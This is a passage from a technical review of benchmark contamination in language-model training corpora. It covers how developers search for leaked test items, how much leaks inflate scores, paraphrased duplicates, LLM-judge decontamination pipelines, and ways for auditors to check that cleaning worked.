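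*MultiSynt/MT* reports its share as 0.0002%, which appears to be the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign added. The rules and benchmarks differ, so these rates can't show which corpus was cleanest. NVIDIA's search for Nemotron also used embeddings and a language model to judge matches, which finds copies that string matching misses.

A benchmark is tiny compared with a corpus, so a low share of deleted documents is weak evidence that the corpus contained few test items. Nemotron's 20,671 examples were 0.09% of the data, but they matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of those NVIDIA checked. Gowtham and colleagues describe their rate as negligible, yet their 243 documents included 322 matches with MMLU items. If each match was with a different question in the 14,042-question test split, about 2.3% of the test was in the corpus. Anyone judging a corpus should therefore check what share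 of each benchmark's items had a match, as well as what share of the documents the developer deleted.

In the K2-Horizon data, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of all matches, and about two-thirds of the deleted documents came from four datasets. Most matches were nearly exact copies. Two sets of 2025 mathematics competition problems and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond had no matches.

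### Why every training stage needs a search

Some developers search for test items only in the data for later stages of training. The Olmo developers concentrate on midtraining, which follows pre-training and uses more carefully selected text, and on a further stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. *Olmo 3* cites earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The Hubble experiments support this, since text inserted only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end.

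This order of priority is reasonable for a developer with little time, but it is a weak reason to skip the web data. A test question that many sites quote appears throughout pre-training, including its last weeks. The search also takes little compute compared with deduplication, and the K2 Team ran it on all its training data.

Instruction-style and synthetic data need to be searched for test items at every stage of training, including pre-training. In the K2-Horizon pre-training corpus, instruction-style reasoning data had the highest contamination rate, at 0.026% of documents, followed by a collection of largely synthetic text that teaches planning and other behaviours, at 0.017%. Synthetic data can contain benchmark problems that developers used as raw material, as well as test questions that the generating model memorised in its own training and reproduced without being asked.

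Comparing wording can miss test items that leak through synthetic tasks. Ivison and colleagues generated 13,565 command-line tasks and found no 13-grams shared between the task descriptions and those in two versions of the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Of six datasets by other developers, only one had any overlap, in 0.2% and 0.5% of its tasks for the two versions. But two programming tasks can have different descriptions and still require the same change to the same project. Reflection therefore also excluded software tasks whose identity or code change matched a held-out test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

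For post-training tasks in general, Beam's search treats two tasks as duplicates if the Jaccard similarity of their 7-character runs is at least 0.95, or at least 0.80 if one of them is a test item. Reflection accepts more false matches at the lower threshold because a leaked test item does more harm than a lost training task. The search can still miss a short test question inside a much longer task, which the 30% rule for web text would catch.

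The search for test items has to come before any step that changes the wording of the training data. To compare training with and without test items, *MultiSynt/MT* searched the English documents before translating them. A search of the translations for English test questions would have found almost nothing.

### Benchmarks published after training

A search for test items can cover only the benchmarks that exist when it runs. Benchmarks published later may also overlap with the training data, since some take their questions from web pages or old exams that were already in the corpus.

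Developers can prepare for new benchmarks by keeping a searchable copy of the exact text used in every training stage, including synthetic data. They can then search it for each benchmark's questions and leave any matches out of the test, as Toutou and colleagues did with their 16 leaked items. Anyone can do the same if the corpus is public; otherwise, outsiders depend on the developer to run the search and report the result.

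## How much leaked test items raise scores

A leaked test item raises a benchmark score if the model answers it correctly but would have got it wrong without the leak. The total effect depends on how many items leaked and how much the leak improves the model's accuracy on them.

### The arithmetic of score inflation

If a fraction f of the test items leaked into the training data, the score is

observed score = f × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − f) × accuracy on clean items

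Suppose a tenth of the items leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly and 60% of the rest. Its score is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the leaked items are as hard as the others, the model would have scored 0.60 without the leak, so the leak raised its score by four percentage points.

Leaked items are sometimes easier than the others. If the model would have answered 80% of them correctly without the leak, its score would have been 0.62, and the leak added only two points. Dropping the leaked items from the test would give 0.60, which overcorrects. The hieroglyphic translation test in the previous section may have had this problem, since its leaked items were shorter than the rest.

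Leaked items can raise a score by at most f times the share of them that the model would otherwise have got wrong. The table gives this maximum in percentage points, assuming the leaked items are of average difficulty.

| Share of items leaked | Model with 30% clean accuracy | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 21.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |

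Memorising leaked test items raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. If two models with clean accuracies of 60% and 70% both memorise the same tenth of a test, they score 64% and 73%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9.

### When inflation changes a ranking

A model whose score is inflated by four points ranks above any uncontaminated model that is less than four points better. If the same leak raises two models' scores about equally, their order usually stays the same.

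Gaps between similar models are often smaller than four points. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters before fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, all five scored between 55.1% and 57.3%. On MMLU, the best model scored 55.67% and the next 54.46%. The second-best model could have closed that gap by memorising about 370 of the 14,042 questions, or 2.7% of the test. The web corpus of Gowtham and colleagues may have contained up to 2.3% of MMLU's questions.

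Even without contamination, a lead of one or two points on a 1,000-question test could easily be chance, because the standard error of a 60% score is 1.5 points. On a test as long as MMLU, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so readers reasonably trust smaller differences, and an undetected leak can mislead them more.

### Early evidence from validation sets

Early measurements were of validation text. In 2021, Lee and colleagues found that 4.60% of C4's validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training data. The share was 14.35% in RealNews, 4.92% in LM1B and 0.72% in Wiki-40B. The wedding sentence appeared 61 times in C4's validation set.

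Transformer-XL, a 2019 model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.11 on validation sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.58 on the others. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens for the duplicated sentences and 24 for the rest.

Repeated sentences tend to be formulaic and easy to predict, which may explain part of this difference. Only about one LM1B validation sentence in 20 had a near-duplicate, so the overlap probably lowered perplexity on the whole set by no more than a point or two. Lee and colleagues warned that such overlap also biases developers towards choosing models that overfit their training data. They did not measure the effect of overlap on question-answering benchmarks.

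### One copy can be enough

Wei and colleagues measured that effect with the Hubble models, inserting benchmark items into the training data with randomly assigned copy counts. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks:

- **PopQA** asks factual questions, which the model answers in its own words.
- **HellaSwag** asks for the most plausible ending to a short description.
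- **PIQA** asks which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem would work.

The same models needed many more copies to reproduce a passage word for word, but a multiple-choice test requires much less. The testing program computes the model's loss on each answer and counts the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. If the right answer has a loss of 2.05 and a wrong one 2.00, lowering the right answer's loss by 0.1 makes the model's choice correct. One copy of a test item can therefore correct answers that were nearly right. PopQA has no answer options, but its answers are short, so the model has little text to reproduce.

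Training on some of a benchmark's items hardly helped models answer the others. Accuracy on items with no copies in the training data rose only slightly on PopQA and in some HellaSwag tests, and it fell on WinoGrande and in a few other HellaSwag tests.

WinoGrande items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. For example, one sentence might be "The cup won't fit in the box because the ___ is too large", while its twin ends in "too small". The models were less accurate on the twin of an inserted sentence than on unrelated unseen sentences, probably because they repeated the memorised answer. When Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions but tested them as sentences with a blank, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

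Contamination can also change accuracy on clean items, so a contaminated model's score on those items alone may not exactly match the score it would have had without the leak.

### Copies of a whole test set

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a benchmark that requires written solutions. Its test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on filtered web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of this test set. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on about 6.9 billion tokens.

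A problem counted as solved if the model's final answer was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. The researchers first had to correct a widely used scoring program, which had rejected about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions. An error that large can affect scores more than most contamination does.

With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, which is near zero for models this small. At about 100 copies, the scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The test set then made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest model's. When the researchers changed the numbers in the problems, the scores fell back to the baseline, so the models had not learned to do mathematics.

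#### Loss falls before accuracy rises

A single copy was enough to lower the loss on the test set substantially. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve relating the loss L to the amount of computation C used for training:

L = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

E is the loss the model would approach with unlimited training. It was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies. Almost every model trained with at least one copy had a loss below 3.594. If the formula holds, one copy lowers the loss on the test set more than any amount of clean training can.

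That conclusion depends on extrapolating from five small models to unlimited computation. The supposed limit, a loss of 3.594, is equivalent to a perplexity of 36. Much larger models now solve competition problems, which they could hardly do if they were that uncertain about each token, so the limit is more likely an artifact of the fitted curve.

Accuracy rises later than loss because a model that relies on memory has to reproduce a whole solution, and MATH's solutions are 15 to 1,949 tokens long. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss usually falls in a regular way as a solution goes on. If E is now the loss that remains late in a solution, and A and α describe how fast the rest disappears, the probability of producing all T tokens is about

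P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1 − α) − 1))

With few copies, E is above zero, and each further token lowers the probability of reproducing the solution by about the same factor. If E is 0.05, that term alone reduces the probability of a 400-token solution to about 2 in a billion. With many copies, E is close to zero. If α is also above 1, the probability of each next token approaches 1 so quickly that the probability of the whole solution levels off, and the model can reproduce even long solutions. If α is lower, the probability of the whole solution keeps falling, but more slowly.

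#### The effect of sampling temperature

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. Scores were stable up to a temperature of 0.56. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but only halved the scores of models with 10 copies or fewer. Scores fell most on long solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model's accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400 tokens.

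#### Later training can hide a leak

Schaeffer and colleagues then trained models on up to 16 times as much text without adding further copies of the test set. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH for uncontaminated models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones, because the test set became a smaller share of their training data. Extra text began to raise the loss at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter models, but at one copy in the 93-million-parameter models.

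The larger models may have lost their advantage sooner partly because the amount of extra text grew with model size. At 16 times the usual amount, a 93-million-parameter model trains on about 30 billion tokens and a 34-million-parameter model on about 11 billion, so one copy of the test items makes up a smaller share of the larger model's training data.

Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MATH's training problems, which developers may legitimately use. Test loss fell for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, did not change at 10, and rose above 10. On problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The models were getting better at unfamiliar problems while forgetting memorised solutions. A test score that drops after fine-tuning on similar problems may therefore mean that the earlier score was inflated.

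### What happened when developers removed the leaks

Three checks from 2026 found little change. Two of them retrained a model on cleaned data, and the other rescored a finished model.

*MultiSynt/MT* trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English web text, with and without the documents that matched benchmarks. The two models did about equally well throughout training on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and PIQA. But two-thirds of the removed documents matched BoolQ, which was not one of the five. The matching rule also does not flag widely copied questions, so those could have remained in both versions of the training text.

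*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* used a stricter filter, which removed every document that shared a run of 13 words with an item from any of 12 benchmarks. This deleted 0.13% of a 630-million-document web corpus. The study then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, choosing the documents in three ways. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| How the researchers chose the training documents | Before removal | After removal | Change |
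|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.26% | 58.77% | +0.51 |
| By similarity of word frequencies to the benchmarks | 62.39% | 62.17% | −0.22 |
| By similarity of short n-grams to the benchmarks | 59.42% | 59.88% | +0.46 |

Training the random version three times with different seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. None of the changes is clearly larger than that variation.

The experiment could hardly have detected any inflation. Only 161 of the 36,934 test items (0.44%) shared a 13-word run with the corpus. Even if the model had answered all of them correctly because of the leak, the formula gives an inflation of about 0.2 points. Detecting that reliably against a standard deviation of 0.56 would have taken more than 100 training runs of each kind. The result supports the view that this corpus inflated these scores very little, mainly because so few items matched, but it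 doesn't show that leaked items are harmless.

Yang and colleagues flagged test items that resembled their model's training data, then scored the finished model again without those items, rather than retraining it. They used shared 5-grams to compare test items with the pre-training text and embeddings to compare them with the fine-tuning data. The model has 654 million parameters and was trained on 6.2 trillion tokens.

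| Benchmark | Change | All items | Without flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.7 | 78.6 | 76.9 |
| BBH | −0.6 | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| C-Eval | −0.3 | 47.3 | 47.0 |
| IFEval | +0.1 | 75.6 | 75.7 |
| CMMLU | +0.3 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | +0.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | +1.0 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
| MBPP | +2.3 | 45.0 | 47.3 |

Removing the flagged items raised five scores and lowered three. A score rises when the model does worse on the flagged items than on the rest, as it did on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The flagged MBPP items may be harder than the others, which would hide any inflation from leakage.

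Yang and colleagues don't report how many items they flagged, but the formula gives a minimum. For GSM8K's score to fall by 1.7 points to 76.9, they must have flagged at least 7% of the questions, even if the model answered all of those correctly. Inflation could explain part of the fall, or the flagged questions could be easier. An uncontaminated model's scores on the same questions would help to separate the two. A 1.7-point change is large enough to matter, since the base version of this model led its nearest rival on GSM8K by only 1.9.

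### Why insertions and removals give different results

| Study | Model size | Training tokens | How much leaked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 100 and 500 billion | Chosen items, 1 to 256 copies each | One copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks in the 100-billion-token models |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 0.7 to 6.9 billion | The whole MATH test set, 1 to 3,162 copies | Accuracy rose sharply at about 100 copies |
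| *MultiSynt/MT* | 0.6 billion | 100 billion | 0.02% of documents matched | No consistent difference |
| *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* | 1.34 billion | 70 billion | 0.44% of test items matched | Changes within random variation |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.65 billion | 6.2 trillion | Unreported share of test items | −1.7 to +2.3 points |

The insertion experiments measure accuracy on items known to have leaked, while the removal experiments measure the score on a whole benchmark, in which few items may have leaked. If only one item in 200 had leaked, the benchmark score would barely change even if one copy made a model answer that item correctly every time. This is probably the main reason the two retraining checks found so little effect.

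Many matches in ordinary web text, such as the passage matches in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, also don't include the answers, whereas the items inserted in Hubble and the MATH study did.

The Hubble experiments showed that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. One copy of MATH in 6.9 billion tokens makes up the same share of the data as 15 copies in 100 billion tokens or 900 copies in 6.2 trillion. The MATH results therefore probably overstate the effect of one copy in a modern corpus.

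The larger Hubble models, however, needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it. All three checks on cleaned data used models of at most 1.34 billion parameters, so they give little evidence about what larger models would gain from the same leaks.

A test question in the fine-tuning data is likely to raise a score more than the same question in the early web text, because models memorise text from late in training best. The two retraining checks cleaned only pre-training text, so they do not measure the effect of later leaks.

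### Why deduplication does not replace decontamination

Deduplication normally keeps one copy of every item, so it leaves f in the inflation formula unchanged. It can lower a model's accuracy on leaked items, but how much this reduces inflation depends on the test.

Deduplication could remove much of the score gain from leaked written solutions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, cutting 100 copies of MATH to one would lower accuracy from nearly the maximum to about the baseline. Deduplication helps less with short answers and multiple-choice questions, since a single copy raised accuracy in the Hubble models. The remaining copy probably raises scores more in larger models.

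Deduplication also often leaves more than one copy, because it can miss a short question that many otherwise different pages share. Wei and colleagues found 7,540 documents in Hubble's web corpus that overlapped with their inserted texts, although the corpus had already been deduplicated with a Bloom filter.

A developer therefore needs to search the training data for the test items themselves. Deduplication is still a useful backup, because it usually leaves fewer copies of any item the search misses.

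## Paraphrased and translated test items

A search for shared 13-grams misses a 60-token question if tokens 13, 26, 39 and 52 have been replaced, because no unchanged stretch is longer than 12 tokens. A translation shares no n-grams with the original, except any in formulas or code.

Many developers still rely mainly on n-gram matching. *MiST* (2026) describes cybersecurity models whose developers searched all the training data for 13-grams shared with 27,201 pieces of benchmark text. They also avoided generating synthetic data in multiple-choice format so that it would not resemble the tests.

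In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such searches miss by running published search procedures on training texts that pose the same problem as a test item, or one with the same solution. The GPT-3 rule found 6.1% of the matches for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.1% of those for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. All the procedures together found 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. The matches came from the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers had already searched parts of it, so some of the matches that were easier to find had probably been removed.

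### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 training data

Spiesberger and colleagues chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They embedded a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all the post-training data, about 260 GB of text, in two days on eight GPUs. For each test item, they took the 0.1% of training texts with the most similar embeddings. A language model then compared 100 of these per dataset with the test item, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it flagged.

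Every MBPP item had a duplicate among its 100 closest matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Counting only the closest match lowers the CodeForces figure to 28.4%.

The definition of a duplicate is also broad. A training text counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The table breaks down the confirmed matches.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
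|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Paraphrases and translations make up only about 12% of the CodeForces matches and 28% of the MBPP matches. The largest group of matches probably includes many textbook exercises. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the counts of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching task in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers.

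Some matches also contain wrong answers. For an MBPP task on the volume of a sphere, the search found a short function in a C-like language that returns three-quarters of the correct volume, because that language rounds 4/3 down to 1.

To check the first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that pose the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general, and it wrongly accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that 4.5% rate, 99% of MBPP items would get at least one false duplicate in 100 comparisons, even if the data contained no real ones. The second judge should have removed many of these errors. The 40% duplicate rate among MBPP matches sampled from the closest 0.1% is better evidence that duplicates are common, because it is far higher than the errors could produce.

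The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contains exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles. An earlier version of the paper gave the figure as 70%, which is correct only for the larger puzzles. The Olmo developers have since corrected the error.

### Score gains from training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues next fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items. The training examples included step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR, the first benchmark in the table, consists of murder mysteries that a program generated from logic trees.

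| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | New stories with changed clues | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Reordered, renamed and paraphrased | 36.9% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.1%, 50.4% |
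| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Alternative Python solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by over 20 points on stories it had not trained on, about as much as on stories it had trained on. The 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The reworded puzzles did not help on ZebraLogic, but the model had already trained on exact copies of about half the test.

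Fine-tuning on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings left the MuSR score almost unchanged. This is a weak control for MuSR, because the closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

#### Fine-tuning at an estimated natural rate

Training on half a benchmark is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR test with fewer duplicates. For each MBPP item, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, or 4 per 10,000 texts. They applied this rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They trained one copy of each of three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 items after ten epochs.

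| Model | No duplicates | Reworded duplicates | Exact duplicates | Gain from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 11.4 |

The newest version of the paper reports a gain of 10 to 11 points on held-out items, whereas an earlier version's summary reported 13 to 19. The earlier version also concluded that reworded duplicates helped Olmo 3 more than exact ones on unseen items, but the newest version reports that this difference is not statistically significant.

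The gain is less certain for Olmo 3 than for the other two models. After five epochs, the model trained on duplicates scored 56.5% on unseen items and the one trained without them scored 57.4%. The gain appeared later, partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse. Its final score was 51.0%, which is about what guessing would give because the stories have two suspects. The reported p-values also come from comparing the answers of pairs of finished models, and they don't account for variation between training runs.

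The "natural" rate may be too high. It implies about 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP item among the roughly 350 million texts searched, but the count in the paper's appendix is tens to one hundred. That count probably covers only the pairs the judges checked, so the true number could be anywhere between the two. The experiment also added duplicates of all 125 items at once, which made murder mysteries 5% of the training examples.

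### Why paraphrased MMLU questions did not help the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues found no such gain on the original questions when they put paraphrased MMLU questions into the pre-training data of their Hubble models. The two studies differ in several ways.

In a 2023 experiment cited by Spiesberger and colleagues, Shuo Yang and others fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on reworded test items, including MMLU questions, and raised their scores on the originals. The benchmark alone therefore can't explain the Hubble result. The earlier Hubble finding that late insertions have more effect than early ones also suggests that the training stage matters.

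Over ten epochs, each seen MuSR item reached the model 40 times in reworded form. Hubble's insertions went up to 256 copies, so the number of copies doesn't explain the difference, but their concentration in the training data might. The fine-tuning runs covered at most about 205 million tokens, compared with 100 billion for the smaller Hubble corpus. An item seen 40 times in fine-tuning therefore appeared at least 75 times as often per token as one inserted 256 times in that corpus.

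The larger Hubble models have 8 billion parameters, about as many as the fine-tuned models. However, the ones trained on the smaller corpus had less than 1% as much training text as Meta's Llama 3 models, so they were probably much weaker. Kazdan and colleagues found that stronger models respond more similarly to a text and its translation, which suggests that a weak model may gain little from training on a paraphrase of a test item.

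MMLU mostly asks for separate facts, while MuSR stories share a structure that a model can learn from a few examples. This difference helps explain the gain on held-out MuSR stories, but not why the Hubble models failed on questions they had trained on in paraphrased form, even though they learned facts from paraphrased biographies.

The difference most likely comes from the training stage and the concentration of the duplicates, and also from the use of weaker models. Fine-tuning a Hubble model on the same paraphrased questions would test the effect of stage and concentration, since only those would change.

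### Score inflation or a learned skill

A gain on held-out items is hard to classify because the definition of score inflation refers to unseen items "of the same kind". If that phrase means other MuSR stories, the gain is not inflation, since the model never trained on the held-out stories. If it means other reasoning problems about a written story, the gain may be entirely inflation.

The argument that MuSR scores are inflated is based on how the benchmark was made. Its generating program builds every murder mystery from branches on means, motive, opportunity and suspicious facts. A model can learn this pattern from 125 stories and apply it to the rest without getting better at reasoning about other texts. Olmo 3's score on TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, did not rise. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain limited to the benchmark shallow generalization.

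The argument for a learned skill is that students also improve by practising on past papers, and answering a new question correctly isn't normally considered cheating. The TrueDetective control is also weak, because Olmo 3 scored 28% where guessing gives about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard to show an improvement. Part of the gain also came from the worked solutions. Olmo 3 reached 87.1% on exact duplicates after three epochs with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which itself scores 91.6% on MuSR, and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

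The MBPP result looks more like learning, because training on alternative solutions to MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, by 11.7 points. The MuSR gain looks more like inflation, but settling this would require a related test on which the model starts well above chance.

A common check for leaks is to compare scores on leaked and clean test items, as Toutou and colleagues did with their translation test. This check can miss a leak when training on the leaked items also raises scores on the clean ones. In the MuSR experiment with exact duplicates, training on the duplicates raised scores on both the seen and unseen halves by more than 21 points, but the seen half scored only 0.6 points higher than the unseen half. An auditor who compared only the two halves would conclude that the leak had almost no effect.

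### Finding reworded items with a judge

NVIDIA's search of its post-training data, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, uses n-grams and embeddings only to choose which pairs a language model should read. It has four steps:

1. Reduce each training example to its problem statement and delete text that recurs throughout its dataset.
2. Compare the problem with every benchmark question. One score is the share of the question's 8-grams and 13-grams that appear in the example. The other is the highest cosine similarity between any 512-byte piece of the example and any such piece of the question.
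3. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the closest pairs, assign a label, and rate from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the example would give.
4. Delete the example if any pair gets a contaminating label and a rating of at least 3.

Splitting the texts into pieces means that a short question inside a long task can still produce a close match.

Four of the judge's labels count as contamination. A direct copy repeats the question with at most minor edits, and a paraphrase states the same specific problem in other words. Answer leakage means solving the training problem also gives the benchmark's answer, for instance because the benchmark question is one step of it. Method leakage means the two problems have the same solution method and differ only in surface details or numbers. The judge can also label a pair harmless if the texts share only a topic or format, or are unrelated.

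#### A test on altered questions

To measure the judge's accuracy, NVIDIA altered every command-line task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and every science question in GPQA Diamond in 13 ways and at four strengths. The harmless examples were 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. The table gives the share of altered questions that the judge rated 3 or higher.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
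|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More abstract version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |
| All 13 alterations | 87.5% | 79.1% |

The judge wrongly flagged one of the 12,763 harmless questions. With thresholds strict enough to flag no harmless questions, n-gram overlap alone found about a quarter of the altered questions and embeddings alone found about half. Some misses are reasonable, because a question that has lost most of its words may no longer reveal anything about the original.

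The test measured only the judge, so it doesn't count paraphrases that the full search would miss by leaving them off the shortlist. The harmless examples were also separate exam questions. Real training data contains many exercises that use the same method as a test question, and it is much harder to decide which of those are harmless.

Of the pairs the judge read in NVIDIA's real data, it rated about 3% as severe contamination. The data deleted as a result matched a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 and about 15% of the items in IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions. Of the 1,808 matched questions, 1,254 came from MMLU-Pro. Eight benchmarks, mostly recent ones, had no matches.

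### Cost, false positives and thresholds

NVIDIA's figures imply roughly 23 million training examples and 30,000 benchmark questions, or about 700 billion possible pairs. Since 20,671 examples were deleted and about 3% of the judged pairs were severe, the judge must have processed at least 690,000 pairs, around one in a million. The prompt cuts each text to 8,000 characters, so at four characters per token, 690,000 pairs would contain at most about 2.8 billion tokens. A large developer can afford that, but the same search over trillions of tokens of web text would cost far more, even for the embeddings alone. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded only 1% of the pre-training data for this reason.

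A smaller judge would cost less to run. One of two openly available models fine-tuned on the larger judge's labels found 83.6% of the duplicates on CodeForces, and 97.3% of the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. But a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates. If only 4 pairs in 10,000 were duplicates and the model made errors at the same rate, about one in 24 flagged pairs would be a real duplicate. Errors should be rarer on random text than on the similar pairs used in the test, but a small judge still works best after a shortlisting step has removed most of the unrelated text.

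The shortlist and the deletion rule need different thresholds, because a loose shortlist only gives the judge more pairs to read, while a loose deletion rule removes useful text. NVIDIA sends a pair to the judge if its cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or it shares at least half of the question's n-grams. Yang and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.8 for their fine-tuning data and had people inspect the pairs that a language model had judged. In the Olmo 3 search, 60% to 85% of the pairs above 0.8 were duplicates, so deleting at that threshold without a judge would have removed many harmless texts. Duplicates were common between 0.4 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have missed many. These numbers apply to one encoder and two programming benchmarks, so a developer using another encoder should label a sample of pairs by hand before choosing a cut-off.

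Limiting the number of candidates per question can also leave paraphrases in the data. NVIDIA's shortlist takes the 20 best matches for each question by combined score and the top two by each separate score, for a maximum of 24. If this limit applies to a whole dataset, at least 76 of 100 paraphrases of one question would stay in the data. Repeating the search after each round of deletions would expose the rest.

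Method leakage is the hardest category to set a threshold for. If each of the 257 test tasks in MBPP really has duplicates in 4 of every 10,000 training texts, and few texts match more than one task, deleting all of these duplicates would remove about 10% of the data. Much of that would be ordinary exercises from which a model learns to program. A developer can reasonably delete copies, paraphrases, translations and leaked answers, but keep problems that share only a standard method. Scores on easy programming tests will then partly reflect practice on very similar tasks.

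## How to check that the cleaning worked

A cleaning report usually gives how much text the developer deleted, which doesn't show how many copies or benchmark items remain. An auditor who has the corpus should search it before testing the model, because a model can train on a passage many times without reproducing it in any particular test.

### Searching the corpus again

The auditor should use a different method from the developer's. If the developer used MinHash, a second pass with the same settings will mostly repeat the first, but a suffix array can find copied paragraphs that MinHash misses.

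An auditor can check for remaining duplicates using a sample of documents, but has to compare the sample with the whole corpus. If a sampled document has one copy elsewhere, a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including that copy too, so a search within the sample would miss nearly all such pairs. If 10,000 sampled documents have no match anywhere in the corpus, the true share with a match is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In a corpus of a billion documents, up to 300,000 could still have a match.

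Reading a few hundred pairs near the similarity threshold shows where the pipeline deleted distinct texts and where it kept copies. If the threshold is 0.8, pairs that score 0.80 to 0.85 include some of the wrongly deleted texts, and pairs that score 0.75 to 0.80 include some of the missed copies. The auditor can check the deletions only if the developer saved the deleted text.

Planted text reveals copies that every search misses. For the Hubble corpora, Wei and colleagues planted text so that it looked like ordinary data. They placed each item between two existing documents, never split an item across two training sequences, and dropped short items that would have matched unrelated text by chance. They planted the text after cleaning because they were studying memorisation. An auditor should instead plant it before cleaning, without telling the cleaning team which items are planted, and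 count how many the pipeline deletes.

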